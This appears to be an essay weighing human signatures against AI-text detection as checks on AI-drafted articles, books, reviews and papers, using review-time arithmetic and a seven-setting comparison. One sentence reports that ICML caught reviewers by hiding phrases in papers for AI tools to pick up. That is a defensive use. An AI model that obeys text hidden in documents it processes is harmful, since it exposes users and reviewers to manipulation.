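If a website publishes 1,000 articles a week under one editor's name, reading them all would take her seven full working days, and checking each one for ten minutes would add another 167 hours. Her name is therefore almost no evidence of whether she reviewed any particular article.

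Signing the same number of articles over a year would be different, so a reader needs to know both how much someone signs and how fast. According to ABA Journal, Stephan could have spent 1.5 minutes on each of the 10,000 documents he signed each month. That figure is generous, because it seems to be based on him working every day. If he worked 21 eight-hour days a month, he had about one minute for each document, enough to read 238 words.

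Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, is a harder case. WNYC's *The Future of AI in Journalism* reports that he published more than 600 stories in about six months, mostly from AI drafts. If they averaged 800 words, reading them all would take only 34 hours, and with about 130 working days he could have spent more than an hour and a half on each. The Currency's *An AI upheaval is coming for media* reports that he produced seven on one Wednesday in February, but even then he could have spent just over an hour on each, enough to review them all properly.

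Lichtenberg told Simon and Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties* that he makes the last human judgement on every word. He described "hyper-speed checking" of numbers and quotations across several documents, and admitted that his brain sometimes gets tired. He said he had edited dozens of stories a day before AI existed. An hour is enough time to check a short business story, but nobody outside Fortune can tell how well he checks his seventh story of the day.

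Books take longer to read. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale at Amazon and tries to produce ten a week. If each had 50,000 words, reading ten would take him 35 hours. A buyer can learn from his real name on the cover who published a book, but not much about how carefully he read it.

His output is at least visible, but Coral Hart, whom Krass also mentions, spread hers across 21 pen names. She used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels in a year, or fewer than ten per name, which is fast but not obviously impossible for a person. According to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, Hart deliberately hides her use of AI under her current pen names. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) faced the same problem with 14,419 self-published novels,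 none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. The most productive bylines released dozens of books a year, but the study could count only by byline, so it probably underestimates how much some people publish.

Signing many drafts also weakens the incentive to check them, because most people can lose a job or a reputation only once. If a signer has $30,000 to lose and each draft costs $900 to check, she would be willing to pay for checking up to 33 drafts. If her employer gives her 1,000 to sign, checking them all would cost $900,000, and she would do better to sign them unread and lose her job. A separate fine for each error would avoid this problem, provided she could pay the fines.

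### Seven settings compared

The right safeguard depends on what readers want to know and on who is in a position to catch a mistake.

| Setting | What matters most | Who can find errors | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Who will answer for it | The other side and the judge | A signature |
| Scientific paper | Who can vouch for the data and sources | Reviewers, and later other researchers | A signature, with disclosure of AI used in the research |
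| Op-ed | Whether the author means it and has checked the facts | Editors, then readers | A signature, plus detection if the paper promises human prose |
| Peer review | Whether the reviewer judged the paper herself | The authors and the editor | Both |
| School essay | What the pupil can do | The teacher | Detection as a reason to ask questions, or writing in class |
| Product review | Whether the reviewer has used the product | Other buyers | Neither is enough without proof of purchase |
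| Anonymous political post | Whether the facts are right, and whether one person is posing as many | Anyone, for public facts | Detection of mass posting |

A signature works better for a *court filing* than for anything else in the table. The opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes, and the judge can sanction the signer by name. A detector would add little, because an invented case is equally bad whether a person or a machine invented it, and anyone can check whether the case exists. A signature is a weaker safeguard when nobody contests the filing or when the court only warns the signer.

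Errors in a *scientific paper* can take years to surface. Reviewers see the manuscript but seldom the laboratory, and other scientists may not try to repeat the work. Authors' signatures are valuable because authors know far more than their readers about where the data came from. But authors have less incentive to check their work when errors surface so slowly. Journals could strengthen that incentive by asking for the data and testing a few results before publication.

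An op-ed contains both opinions and facts. Only the author can vouch for the opinions, and Kennedy notes that people who use ghostwriters for their op-eds normally give final approval. Editors can check the facts before publication, and thousands of readers can check them afterwards. Detection becomes relevant when a newspaper has made a promise about the prose. Spiers's contract with the New York Times, for instance, forbids AI in any aspect of writing her columns, and a detector is one of the few ways the paper could test whether a contributor is complying.

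A *peer review* needs both a signature and detection because neither works well alone. The editor normally knows who wrote the review, but the authors often don't. They can spot its mistakes, but an editor may attribute their complaints to disappointment, so a careless reviewer risks little. The authors also asked for an expert's judgement, and could have got a chatbot's without submitting the paper. ICML caught hundreds of reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, but it could do so only because it had hidden phrases in the papers.

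A signature on a school essay is almost useless, because the teacher wants to know what the pupil can do. A detector can give her a reason to ask him about his argument, but even one that is rarely wrong will eventually flag a pupil who wrote his own essay, and a false accusation could do him serious harm. If the result matters, it is safer to have the class write the essay in front of her.

A product review should come from someone who has used the product. A real customer may have a chatbot tidy up her complaint about a kettle, and a fraudster may write praise by hand and sign a plausible name, so the retailer can learn more by checking its sales records than by scanning the prose. It can also check the account's reviewing history. Six years of sensible reviews are better evidence than an unfamiliar full name, even if the account uses a pseudonym. Smirnov (2013), in a dissertation on product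 reviews, points out that research comparing real names with complete anonymity had ignored lasting pseudonyms, which acquire a reputation over time.

Anonymous political posts are the clearest case where compulsory signatures would do harm. A nurse who criticises her hospital, or a citizen who criticises a dangerous government, may have excellent reasons to hide. Judith Donath, a researcher on online communities, argues against real names for most online interaction, and Harvard Magazine's *Can Pseudonyms Make Better Online Citizens?* (2014) reports her view that well-managed pseudonyms can strengthen a community. A detector's flag on the nurse's post means little, since she may have used AI to improve her English or disguise her style. A detector is more useful for finding, say, 5,000 machine-written posts from accounts opened in the same week. Even then, the platform should look at the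 accounts as well as the wording, because a real campaign may give its supporters a template.

### Checking flagged texts first

A publisher with too many articles to check could use a detector to decide where to start. Suppose it has 1,000 articles and can check only 100, the number its detector flags. In the audit of American newspapers, 41 percent of flagged articles and 5 percent of the rest contained errors. At those rates, checking the flagged articles would find 41 with errors, while checking 100 at random would find about nine. The true difference may be smaller than the audit found. But even if flagged articles were only three times as likely to contain errors, at 15 percent against 5, checking them would find 15 with errors, compared with six in a random check.

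This use of a detector requires much less accuracy than accusing a writer does. If the detector wrongly flags a human-written article, the publisher does one unnecessary check, and nobody has to decide whether the writer lied. If the check finds an invented statistic, the publisher can ask the person who signed the article to explain it, whether a person or a machine produced it.

Signers who expect these checks also have more reason to do their own. In the example with a modest penalty, increasing the chance of discovery from 50 to 95 percent raised the signer's expected loss from $500 to $950, enough to make a $900 check worthwhile without a larger penalty.

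But the publisher in this example would miss about 45 errors in the other 900 articles, at the audit's rates. Writers would also learn that they can avoid a check by disguising AI text. The publisher should therefore choose some of the articles it checks at random.

The main objection is that the burden falls on honest people who use AI. A pharmacist who writes in her second language may have a model polish every article and then compare each dose with the official guidance herself. The detector flags every article, so her work always waits for a second check, while a careless colleague who writes without AI is rarely held up. Dhawan reports that some people similarly protested against Claude's watermark because it would cast suspicion on those who use Claude only for editing or proofreading.

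Colleagues who hear about the flags may also trust the pharmacist less, as happened in Schilke and Reimann's experiments to people who admitted using AI. She might reasonably respond by hiding her use of AI, which would be worse for everyone.

Publishers can reduce the burden by keeping flags private and checking a writer less often once her articles have repeatedly passed. If the pharmacist lists what she checked against each source, as the chemist did, the second check may take only a few minutes. The treatment would still be unequal, but tax offices also look harder at returns with unusual deductions, even though many of the people who claim them are honest.

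Dhawan would rather treat everyone alike. She proposes that every op-ed, novel and college essay carry a bibliography, which she calls "proof of sweat", listing its sources and what AI contributed. This would avoid singling out the pharmacist, and the list of sources would help readers check her facts. But the bibliography would still depend on writers to report their use of AI truthfully, which many don't do.

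Delaying honest users of AI by a day is worth it to catch more errors in a leaflet on medicine doses, where a wrong number could kill someone. The delay probably isn't worth it for a column about roses.
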